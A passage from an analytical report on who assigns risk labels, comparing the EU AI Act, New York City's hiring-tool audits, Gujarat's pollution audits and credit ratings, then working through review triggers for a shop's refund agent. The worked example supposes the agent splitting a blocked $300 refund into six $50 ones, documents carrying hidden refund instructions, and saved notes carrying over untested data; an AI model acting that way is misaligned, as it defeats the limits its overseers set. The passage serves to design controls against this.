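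The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user determines the purpose of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so anyone who uses one for a purpose listed in Annex III may take on a provider's obligations. The party that knows what the agent is doing would then assign the label. But this reading fits poorly with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

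The European Commission's draft puts more of the responsibility on the provider. If a provider presents a system as suitable for many tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent advertised as able to handle any office task would be high-risk from the start, because screening job applicants is an office task.

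A provider can avoid this by excluding the high-risk uses, but the exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. A line in the terms of service won't be enough if the provider's advertisements or examples invite those uses, for instance if the terms forbid hiring decisions but an advertisement shows a recruiter using the system.

It wouldn't catch a company that rules out hiring in all its documents but knows that customers use the agent for it anyway. Some makers of pelvic mesh escaped the FDA's study orders by changing only the stated use, and a provider of a general-purpose agent can do much the same by changing its documents. Responsibility then passes to customers under Article 25, and many of them will be small employers who have never heard of Annex III.

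A provider could instead enforce the exclusion, by having the agent refuse to score job applicants or by checking for such tasks while it runs. Under the draft, the provider only needs to describe the limits clearly. Technical limits would be better evidence of what the provider intends, though a model that has to recognise hiring tasks would miss some, as any other labeller would.

### Changing the list and the exemptions

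The Commission can change the high-risk categories without a new law. It reviews Annex III every year and can add, change or remove uses. It can also change the four grounds for exemption. Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months, or six if either extends the period. In principle, this is far quicker than the FDA's reclassification of pelvic mesh.

The Commission can add a new high-risk use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and carries a risk at least comparable to the uses already listed. An agent that moves a company's money or deletes its databases could do great damage without falling within any of those areas. The Commission can change the grounds for exemption only if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some systems outside the present grounds are harmless, or that a present ground exempts dangerous ones.

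Evidence of the second kind will be harder to collect now that the registration form no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. With those summaries, the Commission could have read the reasons given for every hiring tool registered as "preparatory" and checked whether providers were applying the term too broadly. It can still count the registrations, but to learn the providers' reasons, authorities have to request each assessment individually.

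Changing the list also does not correct the label when an individual provider has mislabelled its system under the existing rules. An authority must still open a case under Article 80 to do that.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

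The provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant, much as a US device maker decides whether a modification needs a new 510(k). Providers of agents will have to make this judgment often, because they may replace the underlying model several times a year. A provider that launched its hiring agent in November 2027 would have a strong reason to treat each new model as a routine update.

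## New York City's hiring law: employers who decide whether it covers them

The EU's exemption has no track record yet, but New York City has enforced a similar rule since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have checked the results. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and employees up for promotion, but only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether it does, and the law doesn't require them to report their conclusion to anyone.

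### Audits and notices

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) calls such software an automated employment decision tool. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

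The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so under that law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

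The auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But an audit happens only if the employer first decides that the law applies.

### How the rules define "substantially assist or replace"

The Council limited the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined that phrase. Under its final rule, a tool is covered if the employer does one of three things with the tool's score, ranking or other simple output:

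1. relies on it alone
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a person

This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interviewer's rating and 20% to references. The employer needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though most people would say the score substantially assists the decision. If the score counted for 41% and the interview for 39%, the employer would need an audit of the same software.

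The city published the public comments on the first draft of the rule under *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). In one, Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could give two tools equal weight and the law would cover neither, even if no person took part in the decision. The city could perhaps treat the pair as a single tool, but the rule doesn't provide for that.

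That draft, in the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), also covered output used to "modify" a person's conclusion. If a recruiter rates an applicant 8 out of 10, then lowers the rating to 6 after seeing a low software score, the software has modified the conclusion without overruling it. The final rule leaves that word out, so it covers fewer uses of software than the first draft did. It covers more kinds of software, though, because the department dropped the definition's condition about how developers refine and test their models.

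An employer can escape the law without changing its software, by describing the human's role differently. It might say that recruiters read each CV alongside the ranking and give the two equal weight, and it may even tell them to do so. But the ranking determines whose CV they read first. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group objecting to the ten-day notice period, told the city it had received 368,536 applications in a year, or about 1,000 a day. At that volume, recruiters who start at the top of a ranked list may never reach the bottom. For applicants they don't reach, the software is the only factor. The rule covers that case, but nobody could identify it from the employer's written policy.

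The European Commission's draft guidelines reject this kind of argument.

### The employers' case for a narrow definition

SHRM (2023), a society for human resources professionals, wrote that even the narrowed definition was still broad and left employers unsure what it covered. The law firm Seyfarth (2022) asked for definitive guidance on which tools count, and argued that clear rules would get more employers to comply.

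They had some reason to worry, because the Council's definition extends beyond AI to "statistical modeling" and "data analytics". The law could cover a short questionnaire because someone used a computer to fit its scoring weights. The employer would then have to pay for an audit every year and give ten days' notice before using a tool that few people would call AI. In October, Tomkowitz (2026) made a similar complaint for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The complaint was that the definitions in a new set of city AI bills "could capture routine software tools".

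A rule based on how much a tool influences a decision can also be defended, because a tool that barely affects a decision can't do much harm, and because the rule gives employers a reason to rely less on software.

The city could have kept trivial tools out without the weight test. The Council had already listed calculators, spreadsheets, databases and junk email filters as examples of tools the law doesn't cover. The final rule also excludes any tool whose inputs and weights people chose without a computer's help. A formula that gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience is therefore outside the law, however much the employer relies on it. An inspector can check these exclusions by examining the tool, but checking the weight test requires knowing how the employer makes its decisions.

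### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

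| Employers | Number checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The law lets employers email notices to applicants, and the students couldn't see those because they didn't apply for any jobs. Some documents were also hard to find. Students who gave up looking for an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average.

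The 391 employers weren't typical of the city. The researchers drew them at random from a list mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were overrepresented. They had also added employers already known to have posted audits, so the share of ordinary employers that posted one may be below 5%.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law may have worked as intended in that case, although nobody knows whether the company's human reviewers are any fairer. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Several told applicants that they didn't rely solely on such tools, but that doesn't exempt them from the law.

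### Why a missing audit proves nothing

If the public can't find an employer's audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool at all. It might use one but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the tool has too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where nobody can find them. These explanations range from full compliance to deliberate concealment, and outsiders can't tell which one applies.

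Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public can know rather than what the employer has done. Employers needn't disclose that they have exempted themselves, so researchers can count the audits but not the employers that should have posted one. Suppose the law required audits from all 14 employers that had both audits and open jobs in the city. If 20 of the 267 employers studied used covered tools, 70% complied, but if 140 did, 10% complied. The study's count fits either case. The EU's register of exempted systems would at least show which companies had claimed an exemption.

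The published audits can't show how fair hiring tools are in general, either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

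Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant or a federal agency sue for discrimination. Under Local Law 144, repeating a single violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, and Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise clients that staying silent is the smaller risk. The discrimination settlement they cite was for $365,000, which is less than that maximum fine. But an employer pays the fine only if somebody notices the violation, which is unlikely when the employer has decided that the law doesn't cover it.

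The paper recommends covering every system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result or how the developer built the system. Disregarding the employer's stated use would remove most of its discretion, but covering systems regardless of how they were built would bring back employers' complaint about trivial tools, since even a points formula in a spreadsheet produces a score. A narrower change would drop the weight test and keep the technical definition.

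### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department hadn't followed its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it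 benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same counts.

The gap between one and 17 shows that the department was poor at checking documents it already had. It doesn't show how many employers wrongly exempt themselves, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits and so had already accepted that the law might apply to them. An employer that published nothing because it claimed its software carried too little weight in its decisions for the law to apply would not have been on the lists.

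The city relied mostly on complaints to find such employers, and received very few. Even an applicant who knows that software was involved is unlikely to know how much weight it had. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's line for public services, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Sources disagree on whether the city has to wait for complaints before enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law lets the city go to court over any violation and doesn't require a complaint first, which supports the Comptroller's finding that such enforcement is allowed. But it doesn't expressly give the department a right to see how an employer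 weighs its criteria.

### The city's response and 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, with limited resources, it relied mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is only weak evidence of compliance, because most complaints may never have reached the department and employers don't report when they decide they are exempt.

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more often. Demonstrations could help with the weight test, because an inspector who watches recruiters work can see whether they ever open the CVs at the bottom of the list.

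However, the department declined to study why it gets so few complaints, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, which is the process most likely to reach employers that have wrongly exempted themselves.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The Council has also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. If the people running it can find out which employers use hiring tools, including those that have published nothing,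 they could produce the first estimate of how many should have had an audit.

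## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the outside labeller

New York City bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer, but the employer still picks and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a field experiment in which the inspected party neither chose nor paid the auditor.

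Since 1996, factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit an environmental audit every year if they have a high potential to pollute. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. A reading below the legal limit is much like a low-risk label, because it gives the board no reason to act.

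In the ordinary system, the factory hired the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. A reputation for leniency also helped auditors win work.

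### What the researchers changed

The experiment ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the board changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
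2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

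The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reporting was easiest to see in the figures for dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported only 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges reported 59%.

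The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit. The table gives the share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of it.

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements did not bunch just below the threshold as the auditors' readings did. They would have if factories were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass. An auditor who makes up a reading has reason to choose a narrow pass, because it looks less suspicious than a very clean result.

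The same check would work on risk scores for AI agents. Under ARC, a self-rating form on which a single 3 makes an agent high-risk, the equivalent would be many agents with several 2s and no 3. That wouldn't prove cheating, but it would be a good reason to have someone else rescore a sample of them.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from factory-hired auditors falsely showed the factory within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the factories researchers had assigned them. So the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

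About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories whose auditors they had assigned than at the comparison factories. For organic matter in untreated waste water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, against an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

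The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and many of them were still over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to accurate reports only when a penalty was likely.

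About 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform didn't change that. Some said the requirement didn't apply to them, as employers in New York do. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories were among those that stayed out, and choosing a factory's auditor doesn't help if the factory can avoid the audit.

### Four changes tested as one

The researchers tested the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the higher fee, the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus.

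The parts seem to depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If the factory still chooses its auditor, one who passes the checks may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

Two findings are suggestive, though they come from outside the random comparison. Reported pollution at the factories with assigned auditors jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, so that feedback may have contributed too. Later, when the colleges began checking factories that had hired their own auditors, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at other such factories. This suggests that checks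 may help even when the factory still chooses and pays its auditor.

Repeat checks are also the easiest part to copy. The developer of an agent could keep its own classifier, as Anthropic does, and let outsiders relabel a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the four researchers' network, J-PAL, factories now pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. J-PAL also says the experiment reduced air and water pollution by 28%, but the journal article doesn't support a reduction that large for air.

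### Credit ratings: when the buyers also want a good label

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the safest grade. Until 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors, but since then the company issuing the bond or security has paid for them. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, describes the results in the mortgage market. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave AAA ratings to securities built from home loans. Beginning in July 2007, they cut the vast majority of those ratings to junk, and the market for the securities collapsed.

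The agencies' own analysts knew that mortgages were getting riskier. Accurate ratings would have discouraged buyers, slowed the creation of new securities and reduced the agencies' income. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency, where the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the staff who handled new business. But the subcommittee also blamed poor models and too few staff, and changing who paid for the ratings wouldn't have fixed those problems.

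In Gujarat, only the factory wanted a clean report, but many of the investors who relied on credit ratings also wanted high ones, because the law required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets. The subcommittee found that these requirements created pressure for inflated ratings. That pressure would have remained even if investors had paid for the ratings. An AI agent's customers can also want a low risk label, since it spares them paperwork and prompts. One remedy is to make less depend on the label, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed credit ratings from one of its rules on securities offerings, as its *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* explains.

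The aftermath also shows how hard it can be to change who chooses the rating agency. Senator Al Franken proposed an independent board to assign ratings of mortgage securities and similar products. Congress weakened this to a study, after which the SEC could act as it saw fit, according to Carrier Management (2013). In January 2012 the Government Accountability Office identified seven alternative ways to pay the agencies, none of which anyone had put into practice. In December 2012 SEC staff recommended more research (Inside Mortgage Finance, *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*, 2012), and the next step was a round table in May 2013. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had asked for help with reform and was willing to test it.

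### PIP implants: when the labeller doesn't look at the product

Before a breast implant could go on sale in Europe, a private certifier called a notified body had to approve the maker's quality system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet the quality standards. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

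A patient who had her implants removed sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company used the wrong silicone, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the maker's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* summarises the ruling.

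The TÜV Rheinland case shows a weakness that independent payment wouldn't fix. An honest certifier can still approve a dangerous product if it examines the maker's procedures and the maker is hiding what goes into the product. The case doesn't establish that TÜV Rheinland relaxed its standards to please a paying client. In Gujarat, even the randomly assigned auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave a factory time to turn on its cleaning equipment. Only the colleges came unannounced. An outsider who reads the documentation for an AI agent's tool but never runs the tool is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

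PIP's fraud heavily influenced the later revision of EU device law, as Mezher notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017).

### Objections to independent labelling

Independent labelling costs more than a cheap audit that lacks credibility. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the clean-up cost includes the equipment but not the expense of running it.

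Paying an outsider to label every action an agent takes would cost too much, but paying one to check a sample is much cheaper. If one in every 1,000 actions labelled low-risk is actually dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous action. The reviewer still has to recognise the dangerous action, and may need to see a customer's files and messages to do so, which many customers would object to.

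Gujarat had enough qualified auditors. The measurements were standard, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. Far fewer outsiders understand how AI agents fail. Random assignment also gives a good labeller no more work than a bad one, which matters when skill varies. The accuracy bonus dealt with this in Gujarat, but it needs a correct answer to compare against. Waste water can be measured again to check a reading, but the person who rechecked Li and colleagues' risk labels for tools often disagreed with them, so it isn't obvious which labels a bonus should reward.

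Insiders usually know the product better, which is the main argument for delegating certification to a manufacturer's own employees, as the FAA does with Boeing. An auditor can measure a factory's smoke without understanding its production line, but the risk of an agent's action may depend on the customer's data, permissions and intentions. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, though longer assignments also give the two sides more time to become friendly. Alternatively, the insider could write the label and the reasons for it, and an outsider could recheck a random sample. The outsider would then have fewer cases to understand and could study each one properly.

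A central body that assigns labellers can itself come under the influence of the industry or the government. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), call for random assignment. But they also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. The central government chooses the agency that runs the scheme, can give it binding directions and can dismiss it early. In March 2026 the ministry gave the job to the National Productivity Council, which, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, belongs to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. The auditors' independence from factories therefore depends on an agency that isn't independent of the government. This doesn't prove capture, and the scheme has hardly started. In late May the council was still preparing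 auditors' application forms. Capture can also happen lower down, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed assigned credit ratings as an elaborate scheme with a high risk of unintended consequences. It proposed letting outside firms challenge a published rating before the Federal Reserve. If the challenge succeeded, banks would have to hold the maximum capital against the security until it had a sound rating. This would reward outsiders for finding labels that are too generous, without requiring a central body to assign every labeller. Someone would still have to judge the challenges, and challengers would need information that a company labelling its own AI agents could withhold.

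## When a label on an agent's action should be reviewed: a worked example

In this example, an online shop's AI agent answers complaints and can pay refunds. The head of customer service labels refunds of up to $50 low risk, so the agent pays them immediately, while larger ones wait for an employee. The shop based the label on a careful first review, in which it ran the agent on old complaints about cheap items and found that the agent rarely paid anyone without a valid claim.

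Employees soon complain about the queue of larger refunds. Because the agent has done well with a $50 limit, the head of customer service raises it by half at the next review. The shop does the same at the four reviews after that, each time asking only whether the new limit is a reasonable step up from the last one.

| Review | New limit | Rise over the last limit | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
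| Original | $50.00 | | 1.0 |
| 1 | $75.00 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | $112.50 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 3 | $168.75 | 50% | 3.4 |
| 4 | $253.13 | 50% | 5.1 |
| 5 | $379.69 | 50% | 7.6 |

Small changes add up in the same way when the FDA compares each new medical device only with its predecessor. The agent's good record on $50 refunds is weak evidence that it will handle $380 refunds well, because those involve different goods and attract more determined fraudsters.

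The value of a check also grows with the size of the refund. Suppose an employee's check costs $20 and always catches a wrong refund, which would otherwise lose the shop the full amount. Checking $50 refunds then saves money only if more than 40% of them are wrong, so the original label made sense even for a mediocre agent. Checking $380 refunds saves money if more than about 5% are wrong. If the agent gets 8% wrong, checking saves money on refunds above $250. The limit passed that amount at the fourth review, and nobody had done this calculation.

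The shop could instead compare every proposed limit with the original $50 and require a full review, with new tests at the new amount, for any limit more than double that. The rise to $75 would pass, but the second step, to $112.50, would require a full review. If the agent does well in that review, the shop has evidence about refunds of $112.50 and can use that figure as its new reference point. The next full review would then come at the fourth step, when the limit passes $225. If the shop moved the reference point without new tests, the limit could again rise through small, untested steps.

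### Six refunds of $50

An agent can also get around a limit on single refunds by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. Suppose a customer wants $300 back, a request that would normally go to an employee. The agent's task is to settle the complaint, and the payment software has rejected one large refund but accepts small ones, so the agent can pay six refunds of $50 at once. Under the shop's rule, all six are correctly labeled low risk.

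A cap on total refunds solves this. If the agent can refund at most $50 per order in 30 days without approval, the second of the six refunds goes to an employee. Customers can place several orders or open several accounts, so the shop also needs a cap for each payment card and one for everything the agent pays out in a day. If refunds usually come to $1,000 a day, a daily cap of $2,000 leaves room for a busy day and still limits losses. The payment software should track these totals because the agent may have no record of earlier conversations. Some honest customers would have to wait for approval, such as someone who returns three $20 shirts from one order.

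Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, puts a cap of this kind on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director limits the combined bank transfer to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits, whether the agent has made a mistake or someone has manipulated it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the case but reports no results.

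### Triggers for a review

A trigger is an event or threshold that forces someone to review a label. The shop could use seven triggers, and staff could find a way around each one.

The most obvious reason to review the label is that the agent has been given wider authority. The shop can keep a copy of the agent's permissions, instructions and model version from the last full review, and hold back any change to them until someone has reviewed it. Many of these reviews would concern trivial edits. But if the copy covered only the permissions, a manager could keep the $50 limit and still widen the agent's authority without a review, by changing the instruction "refund customers whose item arrived broken" to "refund customers who are unhappy".

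New tools or data can also make an action riskier in the middle of a conversation. The shop tested the agent on typed complaints, and now a customer sends a document that might contain hidden instructions to pay a refund. A simple rule would require approval for every refund in a session once the agent opens a source or uses a tool outside the tested set. If a third of customers attach something, a third of the small refunds would go to an employee. The agent could also avoid the rule by saving a note to the customer's file and reading it in a later session that has used nothing else untested. The restriction therefore has to carry over to any session that uses data from a restricted one.

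The third trigger is distance from the original review, which the doubling rule measures. Under this rule, the shop would need two full reviews over the five steps. A manager who knew the rule could ask for $190 at the outset, since $380 is exactly double, or retire the agent and launch a "new" one at the current limit. So the first review must be strict, and a renamed agent should keep the old reference point.

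Comparing the agent's actions with its recent behaviour would be a poor substitute. IMDA suggests human approval for unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. That test works for routes, but the median refund would rise along with the limit, so after the fifth review a refund of $380 might look normal.

The number of refunds matters because small losses add up. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of its refunds at $50 each, the shop loses $100 a week on 200 refunds and $2,500 on 5,000. The shop could review the label whenever weekly refunds exceed twice their number at the last full review. This rule would cause a false alarm after every big sale. The shop would also have to count refunds across all copies of the agent, or a team could stay under the threshold by running several copies.

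After an incident, the shop should suspend the label, then review it. One confirmed fraud might be enough, or three near misses in a month (wrong refunds that an employee or a filter stopped). Reviewing first can leave people exposed for years, as it did with hip implants and pelvic mesh. But at 200 refunds a week and $20 a check, suspension costs $4,000 a week, which gives staff a reason to record a fraud as a "customer dispute". So someone outside customer service should decide what counts as an incident.

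A label can also expire. If nobody renews it within six months, employees go back to handling the refunds, so this trigger works even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the shop has to spend time on a review even when nothing has changed, and a busy manager may renew the label with one click unless renewal requires checking a new sample of refunds.

Some approvals expire in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and another of IMDA's case studies. A user's approval for editing files lasts for one session, but an approval for shell commands can be permanent for a project or command, so the more dangerous permission can last longer. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking the user again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as when someone has added a second instruction to a command that fetches documentation.

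### How many refunds to check

The last trigger is a mislabeled refund found by sampling. Someone checks a random selection of the refunds that the agent paid as low risk, and reviews the label if any should have gone to an employee, such as the fourth claim in a month from the same address.

If 1% of the refunds are mislabelled, each one in the sample has a 99% chance of being correctly labelled. The chance that all of them are correctly labelled is 0.99 raised to the power of the sample size, which falls below 5% at 299 refunds. A sample of 299 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled refund. At $20 each, the checks would cost about $6,000.

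If the sample is clean, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, provided the checker recognises every mislabelled refund. A checker who recognises only half of them would need to look at 598 refunds. One who recognises 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, would need to look at about 2,200. An auditor with no other task should do better than those testers, and the shop can check this by adding some known bad refunds to the sample.

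The sample also has to be random, and someone outside customer service should draw it. Customer service could leave out doubtful cases if it chose the sample, or take more care than usual around the audit if it knew the dates. The shop could also assign the auditor at random, as Gujarat does with factories.

### What makes honest labelling pay

Suppose customer service saves $20 each time it labels a risky refund low risk, because nobody has to review it. Auditors check 1% of the refunds labelled low risk and impose a penalty for each mislabelled one they find, so mislabelling a refund costs customer service 1% of the penalty on average. Honest labelling is cheaper only if that average cost is more than the $20 saved, so the penalty must exceed $2,000, which is 40 times the $50 maximum refund the label allows.

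More audits lower the necessary penalty. If the auditors check 5% of refunds, the penalty only has to exceed $400. If they check 1% and recognise only half of the mislabelled refunds they check, it has to exceed $4,000.

Suspending the low-risk label can have the same effect as a $2,000 fine, which few shops would impose on their own staff over a $50 refund. If employees must review the next 101 refunds each time auditors find a mislabelled one, the reviews cost the team $2,020, at $20 each. This works only if the reviews come out of the team's own budget or time. If head office pays for them, the team keeps the savings from a low-risk label and loses nothing when the label is wrong.

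Likewise, if a company sells agents and its customers bear the losses from mislabelled actions, auditing the company won't change its incentives unless the audit can cost it money or sales. Penalties also do little about honest mistakes, which the shop still has to find by sampling.

### Official guidance on approval

Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval before four kinds of action: high-stakes, irreversible, unusual, and any others that users choose, such as purchases above a set amount. It gives payments as an example of irreversible actions, so under a strict reading an employee would have to approve even a $5 refund. But IMDA's framework isn't binding, and its first version, published in January 2026, also described agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the shop's $50 limit works.

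IMDA lets the organisation that uses the agent choose the checkpoints, so the same organisation labels the actions and pays for the reviews. In the example, that organisation would be the shop, whose head of customer service also wanted a shorter queue.

The May 2026 version added that organisations should define clear triggers for reviewing changes, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. They should also reassess the risks after an anomaly. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that people approve everything by reflex. It could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes, and the shop could tell which only by rechecking some of the approved refunds.

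One of IMDA's case studies shows how unclear the categories can be. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

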